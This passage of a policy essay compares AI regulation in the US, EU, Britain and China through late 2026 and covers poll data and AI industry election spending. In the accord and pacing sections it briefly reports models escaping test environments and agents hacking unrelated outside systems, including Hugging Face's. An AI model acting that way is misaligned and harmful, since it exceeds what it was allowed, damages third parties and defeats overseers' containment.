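Anthrax spores leaked from the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 because workers had removed a clogged filter and not replaced it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. At least 66 people died. Officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Local authorities treated patients and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but they also burned uninspected meat at checkpoints and had stray dogs shot, neither of which did anything about spores in the air.

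The deception was still working in 1988, when Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States. Meselson and several other American scientists found it plausible but wanted more evidence. They could not investigate in the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) used interviews, gravestones and a list of the dead to work out where the victims had been. Of 66 patients whose home and workplace they knew, 60 had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the laboratory to the edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April and rarely did so again that month.

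Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it to American and British leaders, who raised the matter as many as 15 times in 1990 and 1991. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and promised to abolish it. According to Leitenberg, the officials who had run it kept their jobs, and Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors in 2014.

### When governments held back

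| Decision | Harm visible to the public | Military value | Agreement with the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atmospheric tests, 1954 | Yes, after Bravo | High | None | Continued |
| US atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Low, given underground tests | Yes, easy to check | Ended |
| US underground tests, 1963 | Rarely | High | None | Continued |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Some | Low | None | Ended |
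| US chemical weapons, 1969 | Yes | Moderate | None | Kept for retaliation |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1972 | No | Doubtful | Yes, hard to check | Expanded in secret |

In both cases where the United States gave something up, what it gave up had little military value, but six decisions are too few to show which condition matters most. The conditions also affect one another. The military accepted the 1963 treaty because it could still test underground, and without that alternative the same public campaign might have failed. An agreement helped only when each side could see whether the other was keeping it.

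Secrecy weakens the argument that voters will make a democracy careful, because they cannot object to a risk they do not know about. In 1950 the US Navy sprayed bacteria over San Francisco to study how a biological attack would spread, and residents found out only in 1976. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing to build AI is likely to promote similar secrecy and hinder public debate about its risks. Democratic institutions eventually exposed much of what the AEC had hidden, but the House subcommittee held its hearings 17 years after the last atmospheric test in Nevada.

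## AI laws in the United States, Europe, Britain and China since 2023

Governments carried out the nuclear tests themselves, whereas private companies build almost all frontier AI. A government that wants to slow AI development therefore has to restrain those companies, and the length of the delay depends on the kind of rule it uses.

Disclosure duties require developers to publish or report information, such as safety plans or serious incidents. They take staff time but rarely delay a model. Conditions on release require a step such as a test or registration before the public can use a model. They can delay sales, but the developer can keep working on the next model. Limits on development restrict training models or using one model to build another, and they are the only rules that slow the technology itself.

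| Rule | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Disclosure | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Condition on release, limit on development | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure, outside audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
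| US testing framework | Voluntary condition on release | Finished in August 2026 |
| White House accord | Voluntary audits | First deadline on 31 December |
| EU AI Act, duties for frontier models | Disclosure, risk reduction | In force |
| China's registration rules | Condition on release | In force |

None of the rules in force sets a fixed limit on how fast a company may develop models. No democracy requires companies to get approval before selling frontier AI, though most require it for medicines. China's rules for chatbots come closest to such a requirement.

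### American federal policy

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. It required companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report their plans, security and safety test results to the government, but they did not need permission to continue. Few models, if any, had reached the threshold a year later, when the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that federal agencies had completed more than a hundred actions under the order.

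President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described it as a light-touch measure that had relied heavily on voluntary commitments. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), its replacement directed officials to remove barriers to AI development, and the administration followed in July 2025 with a plan of more than 90 actions. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law.

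The administration became more cautious in 2026, after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). Trump then postponed signing an order on frontier models because he had concerns about the policy, but signed one less than two weeks later, on 2 June (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

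Under that order, companies may submit their most advanced models for up to 30 days of government testing before release. Officials discussed the finished framework with four companies in August. In *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), Goryachev notes that the threshold for including a model is classified. The framework was also confidential, and in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump in September to publish it. Without the text, outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are strict or whether the government has ever asked for a delay.

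### The White House accord

In the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped their test environments, and some broke into outside computer systems. On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

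The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

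Outside auditors could still find problems that a company would prefer to ignore. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But auditors are a weak check when the company hires and pays them and they cannot stop a release.

Stricter federal rules may follow. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", and Democrats, whose leaders have called for an AI bill, take control of Congress in January 2027. For now, federal legislation is largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The White House task force is meant partly to prevent overregulation and has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent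 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

### California, New York and Illinois

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the strongest AI safety bill to pass any American legislature. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

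California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection has some force, because developers have since learned to get more capability out of less computing power. But the bill he signed exactly a year later, SB 53, was no broader, and it lets developers decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers.

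New York also weakened its RAISE Act before it was signed. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments removing the ban. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went a little further in July 2026 with a law that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

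Legislators in two large states voted for conditions on release, but both governors used their power over legislation in favour of speed and kept those conditions from becoming law.

Federal politicians have tried to remove even the disclosure duties. In 2025 Congress considered banning state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. The White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026, which the AGORA database tracks, again proposes that federal policy override state AI laws. It was still a proposal in July.

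### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it regulates uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A smaller part, which has applied since August 2025, regulates general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold the United States set in 2023. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

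A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to define in advance the level of risk they will not accept, and to continue developing or selling a model only if its risks stay below that level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Developers judge their own models and do not have to wait for approval, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and order them to withdraw a model. No other democracy has comparable powers over frontier AI in force.

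Europe has postponed other parts of the act. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for many high-risk uses would have applied.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
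| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay came partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready, as the law firm Cobalt explains. The news site Forkast reports that by June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities meant to enforce the act. The Commission was also under pressure to reduce the burden on European business, as it was over chemicals regulation.

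The postponed rules were meant to protect people from unfair or faulty decisions, and would have done little to slow the training of a more powerful model. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, notes that they rolled back nothing already in force. The delay therefore doesn't show that Europe has given up restraint on frontier AI, but it does show that a democracy can pass a strict law and then fail to prepare for enforcing it.

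### Britain, South Korea and Japan

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 the Labour government had not introduced a bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for one in September. Britain relies instead on existing regulators and on its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models with the developers' consent.

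On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law. That order avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage, but it also lets any other G20 member delay the law. Officials from all 20 members, including China and Russia, have endorsed a nonbinding American text that favours light regulation and discourages new regulatory agencies.

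Britain's voluntary testing also depends on American goodwill. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Britain had no law requiring the companies to provide access.

South Korea's comprehensive AI law, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's 2025 law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure rather than penalties for companies, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. The democracies in this comparison range from having an AI law with large fines to having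 no dedicated AI law, so their policies on AI are inconsistent, as they were on GM crops.

### Registration in China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, introduced rules for generative AI in August 2023. Before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion, it must assess the service's security and register it. The regulator can refuse to register a service, so registration works much like a licence. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

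A technical document from February 2024 describes the tests companies must run. They need at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers they sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The 5% limit prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing almost everything.

The document lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", which include inciting subversion and separatism but also promoting violence and spreading false information. Nine concern discrimination, and the other 14 cover matters such as privacy, trade secrets and accuracy in sensitive services. None is specifically about helping someone make a biological weapon or about humans losing control of a system. A government-backed framework published in September 2025 discusses such dangers, but companies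 do not have to follow it.

Since September 2025, China has also required companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a visible mark and another in the file's metadata. The labels help people recognise fraud and fake news, and help censors trace where a post came from.

China's rules therefore combine consumer protection with political control, and the state has most reason to enforce the political part. They restrict the release of models more than American rules do, but they do not limit development. A company can train any model it likes and use it internally without registering it. The regulator's first draft would have made companies ensure that generated content was true and accurate, but the final version only asks them to take effective measures to improve accuracy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a legal study that calls China's AI rules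 "strategically lenient" because they aim to avoid holding back Chinese firms in the global race.

### Which models governments have delayed

| Model | Delay | Who caused it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's Ernie Bot, 2023 | About five months before general release | Chinese regulator | AI and internet rules |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Four weeks offline | Italian data protection authority | Privacy law |
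| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | At least two weeks offline | US Commerce Department | Export controls |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Some weeks with limited access | White House | Informal request |
| An OpenAI model, September 2026 | Not announced | OpenAI | Its own decision |
| An Anthropic model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Its own decision |

The clearest case of an AI-specific rule delaying a leading model comes from China, an autocracy. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, after new rules had taken effect. Some of the delay may have been technical, and invited users could try the chatbot earlier. Ernie Bot was also well behind the best American models.

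The American government has delayed frontier models without using an AI safety law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the ban extended to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence. The firm described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

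Two weeks later the government let a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Meanwhile, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that there was "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, had reviewed research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those of other available models, including Chinese ones.

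These restrictions show that a democratic government can hold back a leading company's commercially valuable product within days. The reason was national security, so rivalry with other countries encouraged restraint here, as it did with virus research in China. But the episode is a poor precedent for reliable restraint, because officials published no standard that companies could use to predict a ban or get one lifted, and another administration could decline to act on the same evidence.

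The companies' own delays were at least as long. OpenAI postponed a model in September because its researchers had raised security concerns (Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026)). In November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, with a decision in January on whether to extend it. Accounts differ on what it delayed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a postponed release and limits on use by employees. Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) describes a later start to the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Only a later start to training would slow development directly.

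### The race argument

Politicians who oppose AI rules often argue that the rules would benefit China. They reason that the most capable AI may bring great military and economic power, and that an American law binds only companies under American jurisdiction. If the law slows those companies, Chinese companies will catch up and build the dangerous systems anyway, under a government that Americans cannot influence. If the United States stays ahead, it can later use its lead to set safety rules for everyone. In their view, this makes a temporary increase in risk worth accepting.

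Officials and companies have publicly made parts of this argument. Vice President JD Vance described AI as a struggle between democratic and authoritarian models of government, and OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to Abiri. In May 2026, David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" (CGTN).

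Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that the argument needs three assumptions and that all of them are false. The first is that deregulation produces a lasting lead. AI techniques spread quickly, and the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is a good reason to doubt that a few months of extra speed would secure a permanent advantage, but it is weaker evidence that leads don't matter. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, independent assessments by mid-2026 still put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. A lead of that size could matter more if AI does more of the work of building its successors.

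The second assumption is that safety rules slow innovation substantially. Abiri cites a pilot of the US government's voluntary risk framework, in which 67% of participants said it had streamlined their work, and a study in which financial technology firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised 15% more money. These examples suggest clear rules can help a company. But a voluntary framework differs greatly from a limit on training, and the financial firms had chosen to take part.

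The third assumption is that speed makes a country safer overall. Abiri argues that fewer safeguards would make it easier to spread disinformation and build biological weapons, and would eventually increase the risk of losing control of AI. Other countries could use an unsafe American model against the United States, and a system nobody controls would threaten the country that built it as well as its rivals. This is Abiri's strongest point. Similarly, in the model of racing teams, the winner can still cause a disaster.

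The strength of the race argument depends on the kind of rule. It makes little sense against disclosure rules, because publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident barely shortens a lead of several months. A 30-day test before release shortens the lead more, but developers can keep working during the test. The argument is serious against limits on development that bind only one side. But American politicians have also used it against disclosure rules, and the order that Trump revoked in 2025 required companies to do little more than report.

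### Proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the American government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September Amodei called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the company Hugging Face. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that the heads of other major developers supported the call, but policymakers reacted in different ways.

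*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". To control the pace, the government could limit the computing power used for AI research or block training until safeguards are ready. He prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making their models safer (CyberScoop).

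These would be real limits on development, so the race argument applies to them. Suppose the United States leads by eight months, each generation of models requires a 60-day wait, and Chinese companies do not wait. If every day of waiting delayed the next model by a day, the lead would be gone after four generations. A three-month lead would disappear during the second wait. The actual delay would be shorter because engineers could do other work during the wait. Amodei's answer is to keep restricting chip sales to China while seeking an agreement with its government. The plan therefore depends on China either cooperating or staying behind, and on some way to check what it is doing.

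OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on the same day, 30 November. According to The Next Web, they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate.

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that suit itself. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* in *National Review*, noted that Amodei's ideas had met a chilly reception outside the company. The suspicion is reasonable because audits and resident evaluators cost a rich company proportionally less than a small one. An equal slowdown for every developer would also keep the leading companies, including Anthropic, in the lead.

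But the speed limit would most restrict the developer with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. The company has also begun to follow a version of its own proposal, waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build another. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to require. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement (Parekh), so investors evidently did not expect the wait to cost it much. A legislature could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small developers, as New York does, and by letting public officials, rather than the leading companies, decide when a wait should end.

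## Public opinion and industry money in AI politics

Most Americans want stricter AI rules than their politicians have passed. In earlier cases, governments acted on public fear when voters, shoppers or victims could punish those who ignored it. Otherwise, organised industries usually won. Concern about AI is widespread, but few people base their vote on it. The AI industry has also spent heavily on elections, including some spending in favour of stricter rules.

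### What Americans tell pollsters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults from late September. Asked about the pace of AI development in the United States, 64% said it was too fast and 8% too slow. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast". The overall share was almost the same in February, at 63%, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

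These questions let people favor caution without giving anything up, but other pollsters have asked about the tradeoff. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025). Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters supported stricter regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead as a result.

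Voters support caution on AI but prefer safety standards to a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. A temporary ban beat no rules by 63% to 17%. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and may have chosen wording that helps its cause, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it.

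The race argument seems to persuade politicians more than voters. About eight in ten adults in the September survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Still, none of these questions measured whether people would accept a personal sacrifice, such as a later cancer treatment or a smaller pension.

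Voters agree less about who should regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts support for more regulation at 66%, up six points since December 2025. Its respondents most trusted independent experts to regulate AI, ahead of the government and the industry. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup (2026). Voters are almost evenly split on international agreements, which any lasting slowdown would probably need. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 49% wanted it to act alone.

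### Self-driving cars in three democracies

In *Multidimensional preference for technology risk regulation*, Hemesath and Tepe (2024) tested whether people in different democracies want different rules for the same technology. They asked 1,188 people in the United States, 1,135 in Japan and 1,174 in Germany about self-driving cars. Respondents compared hypothetical sets of rules that differed in product safety, regulatory oversight, legal liability, ethical priorities, data protection and human supervision.

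This method, a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature matters when people judge the whole package. Suppose respondents choose 60% of the packages with strict safety rules and 40% of those with lax ones. If the other features vary at random, strict rules raise a package's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points.

Hemesath and Tepe found that people in all three countries preferred stricter safety rules and more legal responsibility for manufacturers. Political beliefs and attitudes to technology made very little difference to these preferences. There were some cultural differences over privacy and ethical priorities, but no systematic differences between the countries.

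The laws differ much more than the preferences. Germany passed a law in 2021 that requires a person to supervise driverless cars remotely. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on such cars, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting general safety standards. Public opinion alone therefore cannot explain the rules. The experiment included no autocracies, so it cannot show whether people living under them have the same preferences.

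### Europe and China

Many Europeans share Americans' worries about AI. In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, 84% of respondents said AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covered 25 countries but not China, found that half of adults in Italy and in the United States were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea.

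Chinese respondents are much more enthusiastic about AI. In the polling company Ipsos's *AI Monitor* (2024), 83% of them said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country's population, and people may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. But the result fits the 2026 survey in which the preference for safety over innovation was weakest in China and India. Public hostility helped keep GM food crops out of Chinese fields for years, but if Chinese people mostly like AI, their government faces little similar pressure to slow it down.

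### Agreeing with a pollster and voting

In the November 2026 midterm elections, about four in ten American voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Commentators disagreed about how much AI mattered. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan as saying AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that a majority told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue.

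Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the questions. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares several surveys, including one of 1,952 registered voters that was run by the polling company TrueDot and paid for by OpenAI. TrueDot asked a random half of its respondents how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes.

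| Survey | What it asked about the vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centres were | 56% crucial or major |
| AP Voter Poll | How big a factor AI data centres were | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, one half | How much data centres influenced it | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot, other half | Whether data centres influenced it at all | 33% yes |
| TrueDot | The most important issue | 3% data centres, 14th of 15 |
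| Buchanan's firm, Cygnal | What drove it | 1% AI |

OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the 24-point gap between the two halves is far too large to be due to chance, and it shows how easily a pollster can make an issue look important. The 56% in NBC's exit poll is also well below the 90% who called government corruption a crucial or major factor and the 89% who said the same about the cost of living.

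A few percent of voters can still decide a close election. If 3% of voters choose mainly on data centres, and they favour one candidate by three to one instead of splitting evenly, the margin moves by 1.5 points. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won by about five points, so a 1.5-point shift would not have changed the result.

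Voters who care about AI also have trouble knowing whom to support. Labow reports that in the September survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A party that ignores the issue is therefore unlikely to lose many votes to the other.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters acted more decisively when they could vote directly on data centres. Mills cites a count in which the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. Lundry, who used a different list, counted 46 of 47. About 73% of the votes in those contests were for restrictions. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, notes that 21 measures were in Ohio, where 71% of people in an October poll favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

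These landslides are weaker evidence of national opinion than they seem, because only about 260,000 people voted in them, mostly in places where opponents had already organised. Voters also object more to data centres closer to home. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres nationally, they split 40% to 40%, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. People who live near a data centre, like those who live near a reactor, bear downsides they can see, and a local vote lets them refuse it.

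Most opponents of data centres had reasons other than AI safety. When TrueDot asked people what worried them about data centres, 23% named higher electricity bills and 15% named harm from AI. A company that cannot build in one Ohio town may build in the next state, or abroad. If enough places refused, computing power would grow more slowly and AI development probably would too, but nobody would have designed the delay to give researchers time for safety work.

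Opposition to data centres helped some candidates, or at least did not hurt them. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had included it in their platforms (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). The new governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026). CBS News (2026) found that Ohioans who opposed local data centres voted for Brown. But 87% of Democrats nationally oppose data centres, compared with 62% of Republicans, so many of those Ohioans would have voted for Brown anyway.

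### Two networks of donors

AI companies and their investors mostly spend election money through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million (Sataua, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, 2026). The group announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

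Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and in February Anthropic announced $20 million for a related nonprofit, Public First Action (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that it does not spend the money on elections. The two networks both accept some guardrails and differ most over whether a federal standard should override state laws, according to a news story reposted by Rep. Lieu's office.

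AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, mostly before the general election. They spent the most on a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where one of the candidates was Assemblymember Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
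| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham, with a pro-data-centre group | None reported | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Flint | None reported | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Moskowitz | $857,000 for Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | $274,000 for Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Micah Lasher, who defeated Bores, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear win for light regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores also lost despite having more money behind him. In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews attacked her opponent over the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline". In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate contest after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill (Axios, *AI money finds resistance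 on the campaign trail*, 2026).

The industry seems to have noticed that its cause was unpopular. One Leading the Future advertisement in Texas praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI (Texas Tribune (2026)). The network had $31 million ready in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

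Win rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI networks copied, boasted of winning about 92% of its races. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The sides backed by the crypto and AI industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Donations to safe candidates can still buy goodwill, and a large unspent fund can deter legislators from proposing strict laws.

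Lobbying may achieve more than advertising because few voters watch it. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on much besides AI, spent more than $24 million. Companies also lobbied against California's SB 1047 before Governor Newsom vetoed it. But Newsom and Hochul had other reasons to weaken their states' bills, and the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI rules that the industry wanted.

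Both sides have money in AI politics, whereas in gun control the people a law would protect had no comparable funds. In Wilson's terms, AI regulation has become partly interest-group politics. However, the safety side's funds depend heavily on Anthropic and its employees, and Anthropic has its own commercial interests and could stop contributing.

### Employees and unions

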